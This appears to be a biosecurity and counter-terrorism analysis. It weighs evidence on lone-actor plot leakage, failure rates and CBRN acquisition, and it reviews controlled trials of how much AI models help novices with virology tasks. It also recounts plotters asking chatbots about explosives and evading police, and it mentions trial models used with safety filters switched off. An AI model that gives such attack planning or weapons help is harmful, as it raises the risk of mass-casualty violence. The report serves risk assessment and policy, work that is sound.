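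Researchers disagree about whether lone actors are also more careful. Smith and colleagues infer greater secrecy because lone actors lived further from the places where they prepared. A related study, *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2015), suggests that when and where they prepare may help them avoid arrest. But in the sample of 55, only 26% took any steps to keep the plot secret, and most prepared at or near home. This is more direct evidence, since people may travel for reasons other than secrecy. Carelessness is also consistent with long periods of freedom. These attackers typically began revealing their convictions and intentions years before they struck, and many people can do that without consequences if nobody reports them.

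### The plotters missing from the data

All these studies start with people who became known as attackers or plotters. If quiet plotters are more likely to escape notice, the studies overstate how common leakage is. Suppose half of all plotters leak, and 80% of those who leak become known, compared with 40% of those who don't. Two-thirds of known plotters would then be leakers.

The bias can also go the other way. If leakage leads to arrests, a sample of completed attacks will contain too few people who leaked. Rose and Morrison's results are consistent with this. Only two of the 26 people who leaked began their attack, compared with three of the five who didn't leak. But five is a very small group, and the sample includes only people convicted in court, so it excludes attackers who died. The FBI's role also makes the results harder to interpret, because agents may have approached some people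 because they had leaked, and those people then told the agents more.

Schuurman and colleagues warn that the few attackers who keep their plans secret may be the most dangerous. Their examples are Kaczynski and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Andrew Kehoe, who killed 45 people when he bombed a Michigan school in 1927, apparently told nobody either, although people heard explosions on his farm. These cases don't establish how much deadlier quiet attackers are in general.

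It is also unclear whether more committed attackers are more discreet. In *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists*, Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman (2017) found that about four of the 23 attackers with long experience in radical movements took general security measures, compared with three of the ten impulsive ones. They had expected the experienced attackers to be more careful. The numbers don't support that expectation, but they are too small to show that it was wrong.

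Almost all of this evidence concerns guns, bombs and other familiar weapons. There are too few biological plots to measure how often the people behind them talk.

### When the confidant is a machine

None of the five main studies examines AI, and their latest cases date from January 2019. Claims about how AI changes leakage are therefore still conjecture, though the findings on why attackers talk and whom they tell make some effects more plausible than others.

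A model could most easily replace the people attackers approach for practical help. In the sample of 55, 16% had help with planning and 29% with preparation. One European plotter revealed details to someone he was trying to recruit. An attacker who can get practical help from a model has less need to involve anyone who might go to the police.

But much leakage probably has little to do with needing help. Meloy and O'Toole attribute it to excitement, a sense of power, anxiety, and the wish to frighten people or get attention. A chatbot might relieve someone's anxiety, but it can't provide fame or a frightened audience. Some clues are also physical, and an AI adviser wouldn't necessarily prevent them. Relatives of one European plotter found receipts for chemicals, and people around another noticed injuries from his experiments with explosives.

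Replacing even some listeners could reduce the number of attackers stopped. In the invented chain, if attackers confided in one person instead of three, the number stopped would fall from about 15 in 100 to six. A survey that measured only how many attackers leaked would not detect this change, because an attacker who confided in one person would still count as having leaked.

Conversations with a model also leave a new kind of trace. Meloy and O'Toole allowed for means of communication "yet to be invented", but they defined leakage as communication to a third party. For a hosted model, the provider may be that third party (a later section covers providers' access to chat records and the Tumbler Ridge case). A chat log on private hardware is more like a diary. Sirhan wrote "RFK must die" in his diary for months, but the entries didn't prevent the assassination. Police may learn a great deal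 from a computer they seize after an attack, but too late to prevent it. When the operator is a university or a company, someone other than the user could choose to read the logs before an attack.

Righetti's model gives a rough limit on how much losing warnings could add to the risk. Getting caught is one of several ways to fail at the operational stage, where about a third of people with doctorates fail. Even if detection caused all of those failures and private AI prevented every one, the risk from this group would rise by only about half. The risk from the two less expert groups, which succeed about a quarter of the time, could almost quadruple, though many of their failures must have other causes. Both limits assume that the attempt rate stays the same, but more people might try if they thought they were less likely to get caught.

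## Why most plots fail

Police arrest some plotters. Others give up, lack the skill to make what they need, can't obtain the materials, or carry out an attack that harms nobody. AI would not affect all of these failures equally. Good advice might help a plotter who lacks skill, but it does little for one who has lost interest or been arrested.

### Where plots end

Among lone-actor plots in Europe, attacks that killed nobody outnumbered plots that ended before an attack. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, used 2000 to 2014 data from the same project as Ellis and colleagues. Their averages imply about 98 plots, of which about 26 ended before an attack. The other 72 became attacks, of which 24 killed someone and 48 killed nobody. Some of those 48 attackers may not have meant to kill, and the data omit plotters who quietly gave up. But the figures suggest that the police were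 not the main reason so few plots were fatal.

Incompetence was a more common reason for failure. A man carrying six pipe bombs on a busy Stockholm street killed only himself when one went off. Almost a third of the plots involved explosives, but explosives caused only 4% of the deaths, all eight of them in Anders Breivik's Oslo bombing. A third of attacks involved firearms, which caused almost 90% of the deaths. A gun comes ready to use, whereas a bomber usually has to make the bomb alone.

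Failing to obtain materials doesn't always end a plot. Breivik failed to buy weapons from criminals abroad, then killed most of his victims with guns he owned legally.

The chance of failure also grows with each task a plot requires. As a rough check on his model, Righetti uses a figure from research on human error, a 30% chance of failing at a complex and unfamiliar task. Someone who has to complete four such tasks in a row has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of succeeding at all of them.

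These causes overlap, which makes them hard to count. A plotter who keeps failing at production may give up, and the record will then list the plot as abandoned. The police also arrest people who would never have succeeded. Suppose that 40 of 100 plots end in arrest and that six of the other 60 succeed. If the people arrested were no more able than the rest, only about four of those 40 plots would have succeeded without the arrests.

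People who abandon one weapon often turn to another. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps on plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 of the CBRN plots in it, and 12 of those led to a later plot with conventional weapons. An Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan in 2017, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before police stopped it.

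Binder suggests that a government might sometimes prefer not to divert plotters from a CBRN weapon if they are likely to fail with it and would otherwise choose a method that works. Likewise, if an AI model's answers convinced a plotter that a biological attack was hopeless, they could make a simpler attack more likely.

### How many obtain a weapon

Righetti uses the START database to estimate how often people who seek a CBRN weapon get one, and finds that 263 of 581 attempts (45%) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, including 10 of the 48 that sought biological agents. The other figures in the table come from subtracting these from his totals. "Everyone else" is mostly organised groups, but includes small cells and unidentified people.

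| Weapon sought | Individuals | Everyone else | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 10 of 48 (21%) | 16 of 82 (20%) | 26 of 130 (20%) |
| Other CBRN | 11 of 34 (32%) | 226 of 417 (54%) | 237 of 451 (53%) |
| All | 21 of 82 (26%) | 242 of 499 (48%) | 263 of 581 (45%) |

Individuals did as badly as everyone else with biological weapons, but much worse with other weapons. Perhaps money and colleagues help less in biology, where skill is scarcer. But there were only ten successes, so the true rate for individuals could be anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

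The percentages are probably too high, because people who quietly gave up are missing from these data too, while someone who obtains a weapon may be noticed by using it or getting caught with it. If, for every recorded failure by an individual seeking a biological agent, three more went unnoticed, the success rate would be 10 in 162, or 6%. Some successes must also go unnoticed because the person never uses the weapon, but these are probably fewer.

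Righetti notes that the figures might instead be too low for his purposes, because many of the attempts involved closely monitored substances, which may be harder to get than general biological equipment. The rate also depends on which cases a researcher includes. An older review of the twentieth century found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one, a rate of 57% that Righetti considers an overestimate.

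"Biological" also covers much more than contagious diseases. About half of the biological events in Binder's report involved toxins, which are poisons produced by living things and don't spread from person to person. The 13 non-toxin cases that Righetti used for his attempt rates seem to come from the same 48 attempts by individuals. A 21% chance of obtaining a biological agent is therefore mostly a chance of obtaining a poison, and is weak evidence about the chance of making a virus.

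Acquiring a weapon is also different from using it. START sorts events into pursuit, possession without use, and attack, according to War on the Rocks, so every attack should include a successful acquisition. Yet Binder counts 284 attacks and attempted attacks among 593 events, while Righetti counts only 263 acquisitions among 581. Binder's 12 extra events can't explain a gap of 21, so the two counts must differ in how some cases are classified, and Righetti's 45% acquisition rate is only approximate.

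Only 65 of the 593 events, or 11%, are known to have killed anyone with a CBRN agent. The true number may be somewhat higher because information is missing for 28 of the attacks. The record also covers little of the period in which attackers could have had capable AI, since START last updated the public version, the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, at the end of 2024.

### How long people keep trying

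A plotter who could eventually succeed may give up long before then. Righetti assumes that, among people who put in at least a month of work, half of those remaining drop out whenever the time required doubles. That leaves half after two months and a quarter after four. The share left after t months is 1/t, or about 33% at three months, 17% at six and 8% at a year.

Righetti illustrates why this matters with an example of ten people, eight of whom would work for one month and two for three. One month of work gives a person a 10% chance of success, and three months give 50%, so the expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI let people make three months' progress in one, all ten would have a 50% chance, and the expected number would rise to five. If AI instead guaranteed success for the two patient people and did nothing for the others, the expected number would rise to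 only 2.8.

More realistic figures give a similar result. Experts and forecasters in Righetti's survey gave a science graduate a median 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. The table combines these estimates with the halving rule and assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months.

| When they stop | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Share of all successes |
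| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before three months | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Three to six months | 17% | 0.8% | 13% |
| Six months to a year | 8% | 3.5% | 29% |
| After a year or more | 8% | 7% | 58% |

Overall, about 1% of those who start would succeed. More than half of the successes come from the one person in 12 who lasts a year. (Righetti's own calculation gives 63%.)

A large increase in the overall success rate requires AI to help the people who would otherwise quit within a few months, because so few last a year. Even if AI guaranteed success to everyone who lasted that long, the rate would rise to only about 9%, below the 11% in Righetti's main AI scenario. If AI instead let everyone do the work in half the time, the rate would double to 2%, without improving anyone's eventual chance of success.

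This also makes the 11% success rate look hard to reach. In Righetti's proposed trial, volunteers work for three months and 11% succeed. Two-thirds of real plotters would have quit by then. If those who stopped between three and six months succeeded as often as the volunteers, those who lasted longer would have to succeed 55% of the time for the overall rate to reach 11%.

The evidence for the halving rule is thin, however. Rose Hadshar's review of case studies found that at least 46% of 13 CBRN plots lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. For 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives, the figures were 67% and 7%. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so some of the plotters would have persisted for longer, but people who gave up early are the least likely to appear in such a review. Righetti's report is also inconsistent about what the survey found. The main text gives the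 share of plotters who lasted three months as about 35%, and the appendix gives it as 50%. As a further check, he looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions, for which there is better data.

Righetti estimates that 35% to 70% of people remain after each doubling. At the low end, about 2% would last a year, and AI that helped only the most patient would hardly matter. At the high end, 28% would last a year, and helping them could raise the overall rate well above 11%.

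Faster work would also make interception less likely. If a plotter had a 3% chance of being noticed each month, through leakage or otherwise, the police would have a 31% chance of discovering a plot that took a year but only 9% for one that took three months. Combined with the halving rule, this means that about 6% of those who start would still be free and working after a year, compared with 30% after three months.

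AI could also change how long people persevere. Someone who gets a useful answer after each failure may keep going longer, although a model that explained the remaining difficulties might discourage some people. Righetti leaves this possibility out of his estimates.

### A wealthy cult and a suspected insider

Aum Shinrikyo had the money and persistence that most lone plotters lack. Righetti cites inflation-adjusted estimates that the Japanese cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion, while al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the September 11 plot. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive non-state effort discovered so far.

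The cult failed anyway. It had trouble with production, and its attempts at delivery also failed. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it, but it had more success after turning to chemicals. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), the main study of the programme, draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row. It offers a lack of tacit knowledge as one explanation for the failures. According to Righetti's summary, a skilled researcher needed six months of practice in a leading laboratory to learn one procedure that the cult may have failed to master. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that biology requires a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training in chemistry can follow a recipe.

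The Aum Shinrikyo case is good evidence that money and determination can't quickly replace practical skill, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do today. Laboratory techniques have become easier since the 1990s, and Righetti notes that many claims about tacit knowledge rely on cases from the 1980s or 1990s. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the cult as a key data point because there are so few cases, which is also a reason not to generalise too confidently from it.

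In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI came to suspect Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, who died before any trial. Bleek knows of no other non-state attempt to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind, except Aum's.

If the FBI was right, one employee with the right job got further than a well-funded cult. An expert insider already has the skill, the equipment and an innocent reason for using it, so AI advice would add little. A lack of intent is the main thing that keeps such a person from attacking. The case fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and have only involved insiders.

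Neither case closely resembles a lone novice with a private model. Aum could pay for equipment and divide the work among its members, while a novice must work alone and may quit after the first few failures. The insider had years of training before the attack. A novice might get expert answers from a model at almost no cost, but would still lack practical skill, a laboratory and a convincing cover story.

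If AI could replace several specialists, a lone plotter might gain some of the advantages of a group without a group's greater risk of exposure. Aum's experience suggests that the AI would have to match good specialists, since the cult's own were not good enough.

### Attacks that need little skill

The difficulty of biological weapons offers little protection where simpler methods are enough. In START's records, which go back to 1932, Binder identifies 12 individuals whose chemical or biological attacks each killed at least five people, and 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Binder concludes that criminals can carry out attacks at least as sophisticated as those of terrorists.

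Binder also says that people who seek these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. START's data can't confirm this, because education is unknown for 393 of its 541 individuals. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education. A degree in an unrelated subject is of little use in a laboratory, but these figures are still a reason to be cautious about generalizing about attackers' abilities.

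Attackers with few ties to extremist groups can also be deadlier than those with many. In *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, a study for the research organisation CNA, McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025) examined about 320 people, excluding Islamist extremists, who carried out attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. They scored each person's ties to other extremists, including accomplices, training and online contacts, and divided the attackers into four equal groups.

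The least affiliated group includes the gunman who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017. His attack left 927 people dead or injured in total. The second row shows the approximate figures without him.

| Ties to extremists | Average killed | Average killed or injured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest quarter | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Weakest quarter without Las Vegas | about 1 | about 3.9 |
| Second-weakest quarter | 0.75 | 2.3 |
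| Second-strongest quarter | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Strongest quarter | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The pattern holds when the Las Vegas attack is excluded, but much of it may reflect what the attackers wanted. Environmental and animal rights extremists tended to have strong ties, and they mostly attacked property. Their attacks averaged no deaths or injuries. When McBride and colleagues looked only at the 114 cases in which someone was hurt, they found no significant difference in deaths between the four groups. The least affiliated attackers still caused more deaths and injuries combined than the two most affiliated groups.

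Other studies conflict on the direction of the effect. McBride and colleagues cite one that found 0.62 deaths per incident for lone actors and 1.60 for groups, and another that estimated more than twice as many deaths for American lone actors as for groups. Their own data can't show whether people with weaker ties are more likely to succeed, because everyone in the database had carried out an attack. Even among these attackers, 57% did not hurt anyone.

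The findings show that someone can kill many people without an organisation's help. For a shooting, an attacker may already have everything the plot requires, so AI has less room to improve the odds than it does in biology. But simple attacks are much more common, so a small change in their success rate could matter. If there were 100 simple attempts a year and AI raised the success rate from 30% to 33%, it would add three successful attacks a year. If someone tried to start an epidemic once every ten years and AI raised the chance of success from 1% to 10%, it would add one success in about 110 years. The epidemic could still cause more deaths in total, but the additional simple attacks would show up in the records first.

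## What controlled trials show about AI help

A controlled trial can show whether a good adviser makes success more likely at a single stage of a plot, which records of past plots can't. RAND, an American research institute, published an early planning exercise in January 2024. It found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot's help and plans written with the internet alone. Models have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest. Two studies from February 2026 tested models from 2025, one on laboratory work and the other on tasks done at a computer.

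### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

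The five tasks resembled parts of the work of making a virus: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and analysing samples. The main test was whether a person completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

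The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference just missed statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates for the DNA, virus or analysis tasks.

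People with AI tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a lead gained early in a task shows up again at each later step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate for a typical task 1.4-fold (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for the models of mid-2025.

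### Comparison with the ten-point threshold

Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had proposed that AI would pass the laboratory test in his main scenario if it raised novices' success rate by ten percentage points. In this trial, the rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from ten points worse to seven points better, so a true gain of ten points looks unlikely for these participants and these models, though still possible. Tripling the odds from a base of 6.6% would raise the success rate to about 17%, a gain of roughly ten points, and the trial had about a one-in-four chance of missing an effect of that size.

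Righetti's proposed trial would give science graduates three months, which should make success easier than it was here. But its control group could use AI from 2023, while the control group here had none, so the threshold should be harder to reach.

The success rates can't be used directly in Righetti's model. Even without AI, 6.6% of these novices succeeded, far more than the 1% he assumes for science graduates, probably in part because the trial supplied a laboratory and simplified some of the work. The relative gain is easier to apply. The pooled estimate for the three main tasks is 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If every group in Righetti's model gained that much in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.20%, compared with 1.05% in his main AI scenario.

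### Questions answered at a computer

AI helped novices much more with tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computing problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The table shows average scores on three of the sets. The experts in it worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

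| Set of tasks | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

Novices' overall accuracy rose about 3.5-fold with AI, from 5% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. The gap between the odds ratio and the rise in accuracy is larger when people start from a higher level. For someone who already gets half the answers right, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds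 to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%.

Long-Form Virology was the only set where AI brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key research paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. If they are right, some of AI's advantage on the other sets came from finding information rather than reasoning about it. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence either way.

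The sample was also small. Ten novices did all the written and multiple-choice questions, while the other 47 typically did one computing task each. The results are therefore better evidence about these particular questions than about how much novices in general would gain.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. Later users could gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them.

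### Why answers improved more than bench work

A correct reply from the model is enough to complete a question-answering task but not a laboratory task, because the novice still has to carry out the advice, and a mistake at any later step can ruin the result.

Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each, so the chance of completing all five is 3%. If AI raises the chance to 80% at two of the steps, the overall chance rises to 8%. The relative gain is large, but nearly everyone still fails, and a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, a test with many questions measures each person many times, so it can detect a gain even in a small group.

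Laboratory work also involves judgements that tests rarely include. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. AI also seems to help trained scientists less in the laboratory than at their desks. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this difference despite researchers' heavy use of AI.

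Users also need enough knowledge to notice bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all the participants were novices or close to it. If the review is right, trials of novices understate how much AI helps people with basic training, who account for most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model.

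### Missing skill or wrong advice

Many people took the laboratory result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and some of the evidence fits. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group became less confident over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

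But the results across tasks are almost the opposite of what this explanation predicts. AI helped most with growing cells, which depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It did not help people finish the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right materials and method, a problem they could have solved entirely at a desk.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked more closely at the choice of materials for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task and 12 completed it. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which suggested that 44 had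 chosen correctly and then failed at the bench. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right.

Counting only the people who chose the right materials and method raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). If the other 31 people had also started with the right materials and method and done equally well, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. The number would probably be lower, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Lack of skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 failed after making the right choices.

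In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is a reasonable inference about desk work, but it comes from comparing advice, and better advice may not help people who struggle with the hands-on work.

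Writing on behalf of SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think causing harm may require only the quicker skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers less protection than people assume.

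These estimates rest on the scientists' experience rather than measurement, but the trial gives them some support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, although the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make the task difficult. The low completion rate for the three main tasks and Aum Shinrikyo's trouble with production support the other side.

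Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can acquire practical skill, but it is weaker evidence about viruses because, as Danzig points out, chemistry is closer to following a recipe than biology is.

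AI help may be most valuable with undocumented failures, since those take people longest to learn to diagnose. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models were significantly more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. According to AISI, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. That finding conflicts with the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, but without a success rate for people working without AI, it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

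### Planning trials with 2026 models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The existing trials test written plans, and most come from Anthropic, which is assessing its own products.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. Participants who used Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for participants who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best procedures had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one.

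Going from 6.6 fatal mistakes to 4.3 is real progress at the planning stage, but a procedure with that many still wouldn't work. The practical benefit could arrive suddenly, when the last few mistakes disappear, or earlier, if an expert corrects them. Even a perfect procedure would leave the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

The newest trial with an internet-only group is in the June 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ten chemists with doctorates work separately on plans for a chemical attack, seven with the model and three with only the internet. It reports significant uplift over that group and rates the overall benefit as moderate. The plans looked plausible on paper, but the model couldn't solve the remaining problems of physics and scale. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could greatly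 change the estimated gain.

In a separate exercise, five three-person teams, each with a biologist, used the same model to plan a biological attack. They reported that it helped most with delivery and least with obtaining materials and with production. Every plan had critical gaps. The teams rated the model's help themselves, and there was no comparison group, but their ratings suggest that a single figure for uplift would hide large differences between stages.

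The most recent tests, published in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, had no internet-only group either. Biology experts gave the model a middle rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. The novices had the same difficulty in the laboratory a year earlier, and it may persist even as errors become rarer, because users will be less likely to expect them.

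AI models improve faster than trials can test them. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. By late 2026, open-weight models had probably caught up with the mid-2025 models it tested, judging by the usual lag of three to ten months. The trial is therefore a better guide to what private operators could already use than to what they will soon have. Automated tests are faster, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks in these tests no longer distinguish between models.

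### What the trials leave out

In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a member of the trial team calls for a new trial every six months, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. The laboratory trial differs from a plot in at least four ways.

- **Intent.** The volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus and didn't want to hurt anyone, so the trial can't show whether AI makes more people attempt an attack.
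- **Secrecy.** Participants worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory and had no reason to hide failed attempts. A plotter might have to practise less, or in worse conditions, to avoid attention.
- **Obtaining materials.** Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment. Participants had to choose from a list, but they didn't have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. They also did the tasks separately, without joining them into one continuous project.
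- **Quitting.** About 84% of the volunteers attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, whereas only half of serious plotters would last two months under Righetti's halving rule.

Volunteers worked openly, with supplied materials and pay for attending. These conditions make success easier than it would be for a plotter, with or without AI, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of AI. Someone who has to set up a laboratory alone might get more help from a model than a volunteer who finds one ready, or might fail at that stage even with a model's help. Paid attendance could also hide a benefit. In the trial, finishing the cell task six days sooner made little difference because most people who hadn't finished came back the next day, but a plotter close to giving up might not have come back.

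## What attackers have used AI for

The volunteers in the trials had no wish to hurt anyone. Court files, police statements and interviews with former militants describe people who wanted to, but they lack a comparison group without AI. These sources are therefore better evidence of what attackers ask AI for than of whether the answers helped.

### Counting the plots

By late October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. It covers only the use of AI to help prepare attacks, not the more common use of AI to make propaganda.

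Evidence of AI use is sometimes thin. ICCT's opening example is a Montreal teenager arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning but have released few details, so the use could range from a single question to months of detailed advice.

In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe a separate database of plots and attacks from that year, also limited to operational planning. They found that attackers used AI to learn about topics such as explosives and avoiding detection, to create pictures of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics by asking follow-up questions. Most of this belongs to the planning stage, though some of the advice covered production and obtaining materials. These uses differ greatly in importance, since a picture of an attack may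 strengthen someone's resolve but doesn't make the attack easier.

Broader rules for what counts as AI use produce a longer list. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a collection by MEMRI, an organisation that monitors extremist media. The collection covers three years and includes posters, audio and recruitment videos. One of its prominent cases is the attack that killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. According to Broekaert and Clarke, the attacker scouted the area with smart glasses, which is closer to using a hidden camera than to asking an AI for advice.

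ICCT's regional limits also exclude some serious cases. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. None of these lists is a count of attacks that AI made possible.

### What three attackers asked for

On New Year's Day 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says investigators' logs show he had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. OpenAI said at the time that the answers contained information already public online, along with warnings against illegal activity. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Such material was easy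 to find long before chatbots, though ChatGPT probably saved him some time.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. American prosecutors alleged that he had researched explosives with an AI chat program a few months earlier. They also charged a second man with sending him materials, and said the two had experimented together at the bomber's home. If the allegations are right, the second man provided things that a chatbot couldn't and may have mattered more to the outcome than the chatbot did, though he could also have gone to the police.

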